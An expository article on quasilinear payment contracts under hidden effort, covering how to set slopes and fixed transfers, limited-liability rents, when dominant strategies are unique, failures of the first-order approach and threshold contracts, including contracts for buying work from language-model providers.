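# Quasilinear payment contracts under hidden effort: setting the payments and testing for a unique dominant strategy

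## Hidden effort, payment contracts and what counts as an equilibrium

A quasilinear payment contract is a way of paying someone whose effort the payer cannot see. It combines a fixed sum with an amount that varies with a result both sides can observe. A salary plus commission works this way, and so does a crowdsourcing fee that shrinks as a worker's answers become less accurate. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s as part of contract theory, the field for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics. Computer scientists came to the subject later. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) explain in their survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory* that many of contract theory's classic applications have moved online, where they are larger and produce far more data.

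Suppose a firm wants to map air pollution in a city and pays a technician to take readings. A careful technician calibrates the sensor, lets it settle and repeats the measurement, while a careless one just holds it out of a car window. The firm gets a reading either way, and the careless technician's reading may be close to the truth by chance.

The firm is the principal, the party who offers the contract and benefits from the result. The technician is the agent, who chooses an effort e and bears its cost k(e), measured in money. The outcome y, here the reading, is what the principal can observe and base payment on. Economists call the problem of hidden effort moral hazard. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, traces the phrase to the insurance trade and explains it as the risk a principal runs when only conscience keeps the agent from slacking.

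Hidden effort alone does little harm. Rasmusen points out that if output depended only on effort, the principal could work out the effort from the output, pay well for the right output and pay nothing for any other. The difficulty begins when chance also affects output, because several levels of effort could then have produced the same result. The output y must also be something a court can check. Rasmusen gives the example of a customer who promises a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other, which no court could enforce.

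### The order of play

The standard model has five steps:

1. The principal offers a contract.
2. The agent accepts or refuses it.
3. An agent who has accepted chooses an effort, which the principal does not see.
4. Effort and chance together produce the outcome.
5. The principal pays what the contract specifies for that outcome.

The principal moves first and cannot revise the contract later, so choosing one requires predicting the effort it will lead to. The agent then chooses effort, knowing the terms but not yet how random factors will affect the outcome.

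When there are several agents, they all choose at step 3 without seeing one another's choices. If one agent's payment depends on another's outcome, the contract creates a game among the agents. In *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods*, Wadhwa and Dong (2020) therefore model several data buyers paying the same sources as a two-stage game, with payment terms set in the first stage and efforts chosen in the second.

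### The payment and the agent's utility

Wadhwa and Dong write the payment in a general form that covers most of the contracts in this literature:

p = c + h(a, y)

The fixed transfer c does not depend on the outcome, and it may be negative, in which case the agent pays it to the principal. The slope a is a number that sets how strongly the payment varies with the outcome. The function h is the rule that turns the slope and the outcome into money. The agent's utility is the payment minus the cost of effort:

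p − k(e)

In models of data buying k(e) is usually just e, because the modeller measures effort in money from the start.

"Quasilinear" refers to the second formula. Money enters the agent's utility as a plain added term, so an extra dollar is worth the same regardless of the agent's wealth or effort. The term doesn't restrict h, which can be a curve, a step or a single bonus for one result.

Rasmusen shows how much this assumption matters with a numerical example in which both sides can see the agent's effort. Output is 100·log(1 + e). If the agent's utility is the logarithm of the wage minus e², which is not quasilinear, effort is about 0.77 when the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and about 0.63 when the agent makes it. The agent who makes the offer ends up richer, so he values an extra dollar less and works less. If utility is simply the wage minus e², effort is about 6.59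 whoever makes the offer. Under quasilinear utility, the efficient effort does not depend on how the two sides divide the money. For the same reason, adding 50 to c makes the agent 50 better off at every level of effort and does not change which level is best for him.

Two versions of h come up most often. The first is the linear contract, p = c + a·y. If y is revenue and a is 0.2, the agent gets 20 cents of each extra dollar. Some texts, including *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), use "linear contract" only when c = 0, so that the agent receives a share of the reward.

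A linear contract would be useless for the pollution readings, since a higher reading is not a better one. The second version suits them:

p = c − a·(error)²

The firm does not know the true pollution level, so it needs another benchmark for each worker's error. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, compare each worker's number with a prediction fitted to the other workers' numbers. When a worker takes more care, their number varies less around the truth, which lowers the expected squared error and raises the expected payment.

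### Acceptance, liability and the first best

The principal and the agent both make their decisions before the random outcome is known, so they must evaluate uncertain payments. The models here assume that both are risk neutral, so each cares only about the expected amount and values an even chance of 0 or 100 the same as 50 for certain. This assumption is separate from quasilinearity. Rasmusen observes that an agent with utility log(p − e²) makes the same trade-offs between money and effort as one with utility p − e², but dislikes risk.

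An agent accepts a contract only if he expects it to leave him at least as well off as refusing. This is the participation constraint, which many papers call individual rationality. If refusing is worth zero, the expected payment must cover the cost of the effort the agent will choose.

Limited liability is a separate requirement that no payment the agent might actually receive falls below a floor, usually zero. Under the squared-error contract with c = 100 and a = 2, a technician whose error is 3 receives 82, but one whose error is 8 owes the firm 28. The contract therefore breaks the limited-liability rule, even if it is attractive on average. Conversely, Dütting and colleagues note that if payments are never negative and the agent has some action that costs nothing, the participation requirement is met automatically. The usual justification for limited liability is that the principal has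 more money than the agent. The rule also excludes an easy but unrealistic solution in which the agent buys the project from the principal for an upfront fee and carries all the risk.

The benchmark for any contract is the first best, the result the principal would get by observing effort and dictating it. In a small example that Dütting and colleagues use, the agent has three possible actions, which cost him 0, 1 and 2. The principal's reward is 0, 1 or 7, and the three actions give expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6 respectively. A principal who could dictate the action would choose the third, pay its cost of 2 and keep 4 on average.

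Now suppose effort is hidden and the contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three rewards. The agent's expected payments from the three actions are 0, 2 and about 2.67. After costs he has 0, 1 and about 0.67, so he takes the second action. The principal is left with 4 − 2 = 2, half of the first best. The agent keeps 1 of the shortfall, and the rest is lost because he did not take the more productive action.

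### Several agents and the problem of prediction

A single agent can work out the expected utility of each effort and choose the effort with the highest. When payments also depend on what other agents do, an agent's best effort may depend on what the others do, so the principal needs a theory of how the agents will behave. The most common one is Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts in which each agent's effort is best given the efforts of the others.

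Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, has an example that shows why this may not be enough. Headquarters employs two division managers, A and B. Each either works, at a cost of 1, or shirks, at no cost. The contract has no fixed transfer, and a manager receives a bonus a only if his own division succeeds while the other fails. For manager A the probability of that combination is 10% if both work, 15% if only A works, zero if only B works, and 10% if both shirk. The position of B is symmetric. With a bonus of 10, the expected utilities (A's first) are:

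| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| **A shirks** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Both managers working is a Nash equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a manager whose colleague works gets 0 from either working or shirking. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, since a manager who started to work alone would drop from 1 to 0.5. Both managers prefer this second equilibrium. Headquarters designed the bonus to produce the first equilibrium but has little reason to expect it.

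If the bonus rises to 20, a manager whose colleague works gets 1 by working and 0 by shirking, while a manager whose colleague shirks gets 2 either way. Working is now a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it is never worse than the alternative, whatever the other manager does, and is sometimes better. If the bonus rises to 30, working yields 2 rather than 0 if the colleague works, and 3.5 rather than 3 if the colleague shirks. Working is then a unique dominant strategy because it is the manager's only best choice whatever the other manager does.

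The difference between 20 and 30 matters because at 20 the bad equilibrium still exists. If both managers shirk, each gets 2, and neither gains by switching to work.

Published definitions differ on this point. Cai and colleagues require the chosen effort to be strictly better than every other effort. Wadhwa and Dong require only that it be at least as good, and call the equilibrium unique if no other set of efforts passes the same test. Glover's game with a bonus of 20 meets the second definition but not the first. The stricter definition is the right one for ruling out bad equilibria.

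### Why a designer wants dominance

Much of the literature nevertheless requires only a Nash equilibrium. In an early model with many agents, Mookherjee's *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (1984), the principal chooses payments that make the desired efforts a Nash equilibrium. The paper closes with problems this assumption raises, mainly that there may be several equilibria. *Contracting theory with competitive interacting agents* (2016) treats a unique Nash equilibrium as the exception, and so has to assume that the agents share a rule for choosing among equilibria. According to the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), in some cases the best equilibrium of the best contract is worth far more to the principal than the worst one, and no contract guarantees more than the lower amount.

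A unique dominant strategy removes the need for any such rule. An agent who has one can choose an effort without forecasting what the others will do or what they expect of him, a decision Cai and colleagues call fairly trivial. A bad equilibrium can't exist either, because in any other set of efforts at least one agent would gain by switching to his dominant effort. Cai and colleagues contrast this with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a well-known auction design in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy but worse equilibria may also exist.

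The property is rare in games generally, and it can be expensive. In Glover's example, it raises each manager's expected bonus when both work from 1 to more than 2. Halac and co-authors (2020) study an intermediate aim. The principal sets bonuses, which team members learn privately, so that working is the only equilibrium. Working is dominant for each member provided that the higher-ranked members work, so a member still has to form a view about what some of the others will do.

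A unique dominant strategy does not guarantee that the resulting efforts are efficient or that the agents will accept the contract. With a bonus of 30, Glover's managers both work and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both shirked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *Moral hazard in welfare economics* (2017) uses to show that equilibrium play can leave a group of agents worse off than they need be. Under the squared-error contract, a worker can choose an effort without knowing how accurate the other workers are, but needs to know their accuracy before deciding whether to sign, because the expected payment depends on it.

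## Setting the slope and the fixed transfer for one agent

When there is only one agent, the principal can choose the two numbers in the contract almost separately. The slope a determines how hard the agent works. The fixed transfer c, which doesn't affect his effort, determines whether he accepts and how he and the principal divide the gains. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target effort.
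2. Set the slope so that the agent's marginal gain equals his marginal cost at the target. A little more effort should raise his expected payment by exactly as much as it raises his cost.
3. Set the fixed transfer so that the agent expects just as much from accepting as from refusing.

Choosing a good target means looking ahead, because the last two steps determine what each level of effort will cost the principal.

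### Selling the job to a risk-neutral agent

Suppose that the outcome is effort plus noise, y = e + noise, and that the noise averages zero. Let the cost of effort be k(e) = κe²/2, where κ (kappa) sets how quickly the cost climbs. The marginal cost of effort is then κe. Under the linear contract p = c + a·y, a risk-neutral agent expects

c + a·e − κe²/2

Each extra unit of effort raises his expected payment by a, so he works up to the point where κe = a:

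e = a/κ

If κ = 1 and the principal wants an effort of 0.6, the slope has to be 0.6. The agent then expects 0.36 from the variable part of his pay and bears an effort cost of 0.18. If refusing is worth zero to him, the principal can charge him 0.18 for the job by setting c = −0.18.

The transfer leaves the agent with only what he would get by refusing, so the principal keeps the whole surplus, e − κe²/2. This is largest at e = 1/κ, where the marginal cost of effort equals the output it adds. A slope of 1 produces this effort, the transfer is −1/(2κ), and the surplus is 1/(2κ). With κ = 1, the agent pays 0.5, keeps everything he produces and chooses an effort of 1. The principal receives the first-best surplus of 0.5 whatever the noise.

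Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this selling the enterprise to the agent. The approach does not depend on the quadratic cost function. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that with a risk-neutral agent such a contract does at least as well as any other, including contracts that pay on effort directly. If any other contract gives the principal an expected profit of F, the principal can instead offer the agent the whole outcome minus F. The principal then gets F for certain and is no worse off. The agent could choose the same effort and expect the same pay, so he is no worse off either, and he may find an effort he prefers. The principal therefore gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent who can pay the fee.

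If the fee c has to be zero, the principal keeps only the share 1 − a of the output, which is worth (1 − a)·a/κ on average. The principal's best slope is 0.5. With κ = 1, effort falls to 0.5, the principal gets 0.25 and the agent gets 0.125. The remaining 0.125 of the first-best surplus is lost. The principal weakens the incentive because, without a fee, lowering the slope is the only way to keep more of the money.

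### Trading incentives against risk

An agent who buys the job also takes on all of its risk. If he is risk-averse, the principal has to compensate him for that risk to get him to accept. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore treat pay as a way both to allocate risk and to reward work.

The usual model for this trade-off gives the agent constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich he is. His utility is −exp(−r(p − k(e))), and a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. The noise is normal with variance σ². The payment c + a·y is then also normal, with mean c + a·e and variance a²σ². For a normal gamble, averaging this utility function gives a simple answer. The agent values the contract exactly as he would value a certain sum, its certainty equivalent:

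c + a·e − κe²/2 − (r/2)·a²σ²

The last term is the cost of risk. It contains the slope but not the effort, so the agent still chooses e = a/κ. But doubling the slope now also quadruples the cost of risk.

The principal again sets c so that the agent just accepts, and so bears all the costs in the end. Substituting e = a/κ, the surplus is

a/κ − a²/(2κ) − (r/2)·a²σ²

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives 1/κ − a/κ − r·a·σ² = 0, and therefore

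a = 1/(1 + rκσ²)

Take κ = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5. The best slope is 0.5, as a comparison with other slopes confirms:

| Slope | Effort | Effort cost | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Selling the job to this agent would yield no surplus, because the risk would offset the entire gain. At the best slope the surplus is 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the first best, where the principal observes effort and pays a fixed wage. Half of the shortfall comes from lower effort and half from the risk the agent still bears.

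The fixed transfer at slope 0.5 is zero because the agent's expected variable pay of 0.25 exactly covers his effort cost and the cost of risk. In general, the fixed transfer is c = a²(rκσ² − 1)/(2κ), which is zero here only because rκσ² happens to equal 1. The agent pays a fee when rκσ² is below 1 and receives a salary when it is above 1. If the variance in the example rises to 1.5, the slope and the effort both drop to 0.25 and the agent receives a fixed payment of 0.0625.

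As Stole sets out, the formula for a predicts a lower slope when the agent is more averse to risk, when the outcome is a noisier measure of effort, and when marginal cost climbs faster. Marginal cost matters because effort rises by only 1/κ for each unit of slope. If κ is 4, the principal gets a quarter of the extra effort it would get if κ were 1, for the same extra risk.

The principal would therefore pay to reduce noise. Stole considers a second signal that is unrelated to effort but has a correlation ρ with the noise, such as a weather record for a farm. Using it reduces the relevant variance from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, the slope in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.74 and the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.37. The same reasoning supports paying agents based on their performance relative to others who face the same random shocks.

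These formulas assume that the contract is linear and that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion. Stole cautions that effort is independent of c only because of this risk assumption. If a richer agent minded risk less, a larger transfer would also change the best slope.

### Why limited liability leaves the agent a rent

A risk-neutral agent can also be a problem if he has no money to make the required payments. Dean's (2017) game theory lecture slides, *G5212*, mention the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose manager could not have been made to pay $300 billion.

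Suppose a project either succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0). It succeeds with probability 0.4 if the agent shirks and 0.8 if he works, and working costs him 0.1. The slope a is now simply a bonus for success. The agent works if

0.8a − 0.1 ≥ 0.4a

so the bonus must be at least 0.25. At exactly 0.25 he is indifferent. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, on the grounds that a tiny increase in the bonus would settle the matter. If working has to be his only best choice, the principal must actually pay that increase.

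An agent who works expects a bonus payment of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is 0.1 more than his cost. Without limited liability, the principal would set the fixed transfer at c = −0.1. The agent would then receive 0.15 after a success and pay 0.1 after a failure. His average payment would be 0.1, which just covers his cost. Limited liability forbids the payment after a failure, so c can't fall below zero and the agent keeps the extra 0.1, which economists call a limited-liability rent.

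The principal can't recover the 0.1 by collecting it only after a success, because that would cut the bonus below 0.25 and the agent would shirk. The agent can always shirk and still collect the bonus four times in ten, which is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to him, so he will work only if working leaves him at least as well off. The participation constraint no longer matters, because he strictly prefers the contract to refusing. If he had savings of 0.05 that he could lose, the principal could set c = −0.05 and halve the rent, and savings of 0.1 would allow the principal to eliminate it.

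The rent also affects the choice of target. If a success is worth S to the principal, working raises the expected value of the project by 0.4S and costs 0.1, so it is worthwhile whenever S exceeds 0.25. But the principal has to pay 0.2 on average to get the agent to work and nothing to let him shirk, so paying is profitable only if 0.4S exceeds 0.2, or S exceeds 0.5. When S is between 0.25 and 0.5, the principal lets the agent shirk even though work would raise their combined payoff.

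This differs from the loss under risk aversion, where a risk premium compensates the agent for the risk he bears and leaves him no better off than if he had refused the contract. A rent is a transfer that makes him better off, and it causes waste only because the principal tries to avoid paying it.

### When the first-order condition finds the best effort

The second step of the procedure equates marginal gain with marginal cost, which is the first-order condition for the agent's choice. In what economists call the first-order approach, this condition replaces the full requirement that no other effort be better for the agent. The substitution is convenient but can fail, because the condition holds wherever the agent's utility is flat as a function of effort, which could be its highest point, a lower peak or the bottom of a dip.

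With a linear payment and the quadratic cost, the marginal gain from effort is constant and the marginal cost always rises, so the two are equal at only one effort level. That level is the agent's best choice, because the agent gains by working more below it and by working less above it. The same holds whenever expected output rises with effort at a constant or falling rate and marginal cost strictly increases. If even the first bit of effort costs the agent more than it brings in, marginal gain and marginal cost are never equal, and the agent's best choice is zero effort.

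Relying on the first-order condition is less safe when the payment has a threshold. Suppose the agent in the first example, with κ = 1 and c = 0, gets a bonus of 0.6 if the outcome reaches 1 and nothing otherwise, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. Marginal gain equals marginal cost at an effort of about 1.09, and small changes in either direction make him worse off. But at that effort his expected bonus is about 0.40 and his effort cost is 0.59, so he would do better to make no effort. A principal who relied on the first-order condition would wrongly expect him to work hard. Raising c would not help, because he gets c whether or not he works. Raising the bonus to 1 would, because working would then give him about 0.12 more than making no effort.

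The cost of effort can cause a similar problem even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the agent in the success-or-failure example has a middle option that succeeds with probability 0.6 and costs 0.08. He prefers it to shirking only if the bonus is at least 0.4, and to full effort only if the bonus is at most 0.1, so no bonus will make him choose it. Dütting and colleagues give the general rule, due to Hermalin and Katz. A principal cannot induce an action if some random mix of the agent's other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. Here, tossing a coin between shirking and full effort also succeeds 60% of the time, at an average cost of 0.05 instead of 0.08.

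James Mirrlees pointed out the weakness of the first-order approach in the 1970s, when most work on moral hazard relied on it. Economists then looked for conditions that would guarantee it is valid. William Rogerson's (1985) are the best known. The first, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort. The second is roughly that effort reduces the chance of a poor result at a diminishing rate. Dean notes that when there are only two outcomes, this reduces to a simple requirement on how the chance of success changes with effort. With many outcomes, the conditions are very strong. Stole finds it hard to think of many distributions that meet them, and even the normal distribution doesn't. Ian Jewitt (1988) found alternatives that cover more cases, but these rule out limited liability.

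Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, showed that much depends on the agent's reservation utility, what he gets by refusing the contract. Their main example is a manager with $50,000 in assets, logarithmic utility, and output that varies around his effort with a standard deviation of $20,000. Payments can't be negative. If refusing is worth nothing extra to the manager, the best contract for the principal pays him nothing unless output exceeds $113,100, and it calls for effort that produces an average output of $177,200. The manager is then exactly indifferent between this effort and almost none. The possibility that he will choose almost no effort limits what the principal can do, and the first-order condition doesn't account for this limit.

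Once refusing is worth more than about $600 to the manager, the first-order approach gives the right answer. The principal has to offer a more generous contract, and the minimum output for getting paid falls. This raises the manager's utility from working as intended faster than his utility from giving up, so the intended effort becomes his best choice. Azevedo and Wolff prove more generally that, for any positive target effort, the approach is valid if the reservation utility is high enough.

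The theorem requires the monotone likelihood ratio property, and Azevedo and Wolff report failures even at high reservation utilities when output has fat tails. An extreme result is then mostly luck, so the contract doesn't punish a very poor one, and shirking becomes attractive again. The theorem also doesn't specify how high reservation utility must be in a new case. Most importantly for quasilinear contracts, it assumes an agent who values extra money less as his pay rises, and it concerns the cheapest contract for a given effort. It doesn't mean that a principal can repair a badly designed bonus by adding a fixed sum. The safe check for a proposed contract is to compare the agent's utility at the target effort with his utility at every other effort, especially zero.

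### Delegating work to language models

In many jobs the agent decides more than how hard to work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his research moved from models narrowly about pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have several tasks. A recent example of a two-part choice comes from services that run large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, for customers.

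Dütting and colleagues note that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Customers generally can't see inside the service. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) points out that a provider can therefore save money by secretly running a cheaper, weaker model, and suggests paying for measured quality as a remedy.

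Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, worked out what such a contract should look like. Their agent picks one of two models and decides how many tokens to spend on a task. The principal sees only the quality of the answers, measured as the percentage correct, and pays the agent a share a of its value. For each model, quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off:

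quality = M·(1 − exp(−s·x))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and s sets how quickly it gets there. If a token costs t, measured relative to what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to the principal, the first-order condition is a·M·s·exp(−s·x) = t. Solving for x gives

x = (1/s)·ln(a/τ), where τ = t/(M·s)

The number τ is an activation threshold. If the agent's share is below τ, even the first token costs him more than it earns him, so he does nothing.

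The first-order condition now has two such solutions, one for each model, even though the payment is linear, so the agent has to compare them. Typically, he uses the cheap model at low shares and switches to the better one when his share passes a second threshold, where the number of tokens also jumps.

Sreenivas and Larson then add a fixed payment c. Like any fixed transfer, it does not change the agent's choices, which here are the model and the number of tokens. If c can be negative, the principal should set the share to 1, so that the agent chooses both efficiently, and charge a fee equal to the agent's surplus. If c cannot be negative, it should be zero, and the principal chooses only the share. For a given model the best share is √τ, unless the agent would use a different model at that share.

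Sreenivas and Larson ran small open-weight models on 2,962 competition mathematics problems and fitted the quality curve to the results. They allowed for the tokens a model uses before it can produce any answer, a fixed cost that differs between models and so does affect the agent's choice. One pair consisted of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which could reach accuracies of about 50% and 82%. Sreenivas and Larson set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The agent is predicted to switch to the larger model at a share of 0.367, where accuracy on the fitted curves jumps from about 47% to 70%. The formula √τ gives a share of only about 0.23 for the larger model, but at that share the agent would still be using the smaller one. The principal does best to pay just enough to trigger the switch.

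Sreenivas and Larson trained an algorithm by trial and error over 2,000 rounds to see whether an agent could find these choices without knowing the formulas. For the Llama pair, it switched at a share of 0.409. Across the pairs, the switching points were typically within 10–15% of the predictions. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, also settled near the predicted share.

This is good evidence that the calculations work with real accuracy data. It is weaker evidence about actual providers, because Sreenivas and Larson programmed the agent to maximise exactly the profit in the model and chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur. They also gave the algorithm inputs that matched the form of the theoretical solution. When they instead asked three larger language models to make the decisions, all three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but used fewer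 tokens than the most profitable amount.

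## Deciding whether to pay linearly in the outcome

A linear contract pays the agent the same amount for each extra unit of output. A principal who knows exactly how effort changes the probability of each outcome can usually do better with a nonlinear contract. Linear pay makes sense mainly when the principal lacks this knowledge and the agent could exploit that.

### Paying for evidence of effort

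Suppose a project can yield 0, 10 or 20. The agent is risk neutral, payments can't be negative, and working costs him 1.

| Output | Probability if he shirks | Probability if he works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |

Working raises expected output from 8 to 13, so a linear contract needs a slope of 0.2 to make work worthwhile, and it costs the principal 2.6 on average. If the principal instead pays only when output is exactly 10, a bonus of 3.33 is enough, because working raises the chance of that output by 0.3. The average payment then falls to 1.67. Paying only when output is 20 would require a bonus of 10 and cost 4 on average.

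The last column, the likelihood ratio, explains the ranking. An output of 10 is strong evidence of work, while an output of 20 is more valuable but depends more on luck. Carroll (2012) notes in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that when the agent has only two possible actions, the cheapest way to get the costlier one is to pay only for the output with the highest ratio. The example also shows a weakness of such contracts, because an agent who produced 20 would want to hide half of it in order to be paid.

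If the agent is risk averse, it is expensive to put the whole payment on one outcome, so the principal spreads it. The standard condition for the best contract goes back to Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*:

1/u′(p(y)) = λ + μ·f_e(y)/f(y)

Here u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, f(y) is the probability density of outcome y at the target effort, and f_e(y) is the rate at which that density changes with effort. The constants λ and μ come from the participation and incentive constraints. If effort were visible, μ would be zero and a risk-neutral principal would pay a flat wage. With hidden effort, pay is higher for outcomes that are better evidence of effort. Pay is linear in the outcome only for particular combinations of utility function and distribution, such as logarithmic utility with exponentially distributed output.

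This condition relies on the first-order approach, but *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Hart and Grossman, 1983) gives a procedure that does not. For each action, the principal finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it to every alternative. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global. The principal then picks the action with the highest profit, and neither step favours payments that are linear in the outcome.

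Holmstrom's paper also shows that a signal, even a noisy one, belongs in the contract if and only if it reveals something about effort that output alone does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. A farm's weather record qualifies, for example, because it helps to separate effort from luck. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that the original version assumes the first-order approach, in which only comparisons with neighbouring effort levels matter. Limited liability also narrows the principle, because when the best contract pays nothing below some output and the maximum above it, a signal is useful only if it changes where that cut-off should be.

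### A rare and severe penalty

James Mirrlees took the same logic to an extreme in a paper he wrote in 1975 and published in 1999. With normally distributed noise, the evidence of slacking grows without limit as the outcome worsens. The principal can therefore pay a flat wage and impose a penalty only if output falls below a very low threshold.

Take a risk-averse agent whose marginal cost of effort at the target is 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Measure the penalty in units of the agent's utility. To keep him at the target, a slight increase in effort must reduce the expected penalty by as much as it raises his effort cost, which fixes the penalty for each threshold:

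| Threshold below the target | Chance of a penalty | Size of the penalty | Expected loss to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 7,500 | 0.24 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 1 billion | 165 million | 0.16 |

The principal has to compensate the agent for the expected loss. As the threshold moves further away, that loss shrinks towards zero and the contract approaches the first best, with full effort and almost no risk.

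The scheme requires unlimited penalties, so it cannot be used under any limited-liability rule. Both parties must also know the extreme tail of the distribution. Suppose the equipment fails one time in a million and produces a disastrous result whatever the agent does. Under the contract in the last row, that possibility alone lowers his expected utility by 165 units, a thousand times the loss the principal planned for, and he would refuse to sign.

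### Quotas and bonuses

When payments have a floor, the principal has to use rewards instead of penalties. The textbook chapter *Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) proves that if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort and effort has diminishing effects, it is optimal for the principal to pay a risk-neutral agent only for the highest possible output. Carroll calls this prediction fairly unrealistic. A more familiar contract of this kind pays a bonus for reaching a quota.

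*An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which a quota achieves the first best. The outcome is effort e plus exponential noise with a mean of 1. Effort costs the agent e²/2, refusing the contract is worth 1 to the agent, and payments can't be negative. The principal offers 1.5 if the outcome reaches 1. Because the noise is never negative, an effort of 1 guarantees the bonus, and the agent gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The expected outcome is 2, so the principal expects to keep 0.5.

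The best linear contract that never pays less than zero has c = 0 and a slope of √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The agent's effort is also 0.732, and the principal gets 0.464. Jiang uses the example to show another weakness of the first-order approach. The agent's utility has a kink at an effort of 1, because less effort puts the bonus at risk and more effort only raises the agent's cost. Marginal gain never equals marginal cost there, so a principal who searched with the first-order condition would miss the bonus contract and settle for the linear one.

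But the bonus depends on the shape of the noise, and not just on its average. Keep the mean at 1 and change the shape:

| Noise | Effort under the bonus | Principal's profit | Effort under the linear contract | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.464 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.732 | 0.464 |
| Always exactly 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.732 | 0.464 |

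In the last row, the agent reaches the quota without doing anything. The linear contract gives the same result every time because the agent's expected pay depends only on expected output. If the first and last rows are the only possibilities, the bonus yields a higher average profit only when the principal is more than 96% sure of the first.

A third contract, which pays y − 0.5 but never less than zero, beats both. An agent who puts in at least 0.5 units of effort can't produce an outcome below 0.5, so the floor never affects him. He chooses an effort of 1, and the principal gets 0.5 in all three rows. The linear contract fell short of the first best only because, with a fixed transfer of zero, it paid the agent too much at higher slopes.

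### Thresholds for generated text

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) designed threshold contracts for customers who buy text from a language-model provider and can't see which model the provider runs. The customer scores each answer automatically and pays according to the score. She doesn't know exactly what each model costs to run, only that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest.

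The problem resembles a statistical test of whether the answer came from the best model. Suppose the best model passes with probability TP and the cheap one with probability FP, and the best model costs b more to run. A payment B for passing makes the best model worthwhile if B·(TP − FP) is at least b. The smallest such payment is b/(TP − FP), which costs the customer b/(1 − FP/TP) on average. If the best model passes 90% of the time and the cheap one 20%, then for b = 1 the payment is about 1.43 and costs 1.29 on average. With several cheaper models, the customer designs the test against the model, or mixture of models, whose use is hardest to deter.

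Saig and colleagues prove that every cheapest contract of this kind is such a test multiplied by a sum of money. The test that minimises the largest possible payment differs from the one that minimises the average payment. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of the better model, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum when the score reaches a threshold.

One study computed contracts for Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave to answers on 80 prompts. The costs of running the models were rough estimates from electricity use. When those costs were treated as known, the contract with the lowest average payment averaged $4.19 per million tokens but paid up to $10.60. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid at most $6.16 and averaged $4.73. Allowing for uncertain costs raised the lowest average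 by 15%, to $4.82, and the lowest maximum by about 8%, to $6.63. The contract that was cheapest on average paid only for top-quality answers, which might deter a risk-averse provider. The one with the lowest maximum paid nothing for the worst score, a base rate for most answers and extra for the best.

In a second experiment, on programming problems, the easier set of problems required the higher payment. The models' success rates were closer together on that set, so a correct program was weaker evidence that the better model had produced it.

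These contracts assume that both sides know each model's distribution of scores. The provider's only decision is which model to use. In Sreenivas and Larson's later contract, the provider also chooses how many tokens to spend, and the payment is instead a linear share of measured quality.

### When the agent can watch the results

Holmström and Milgrom gave the first well-known argument for linear pay in 1987. Their agent works over a period of time and can see how he is doing. A salesman with a monthly quota, for example, has no reason to sell more once he has reached it, and may as well give up if he falls too far behind. He works hard only when he is near the quota, where the payment schedule is steep. Mirrlees's penalty fails for a similar reason, since an agent who can see that a disastrous outcome is unlikely can safely relax.

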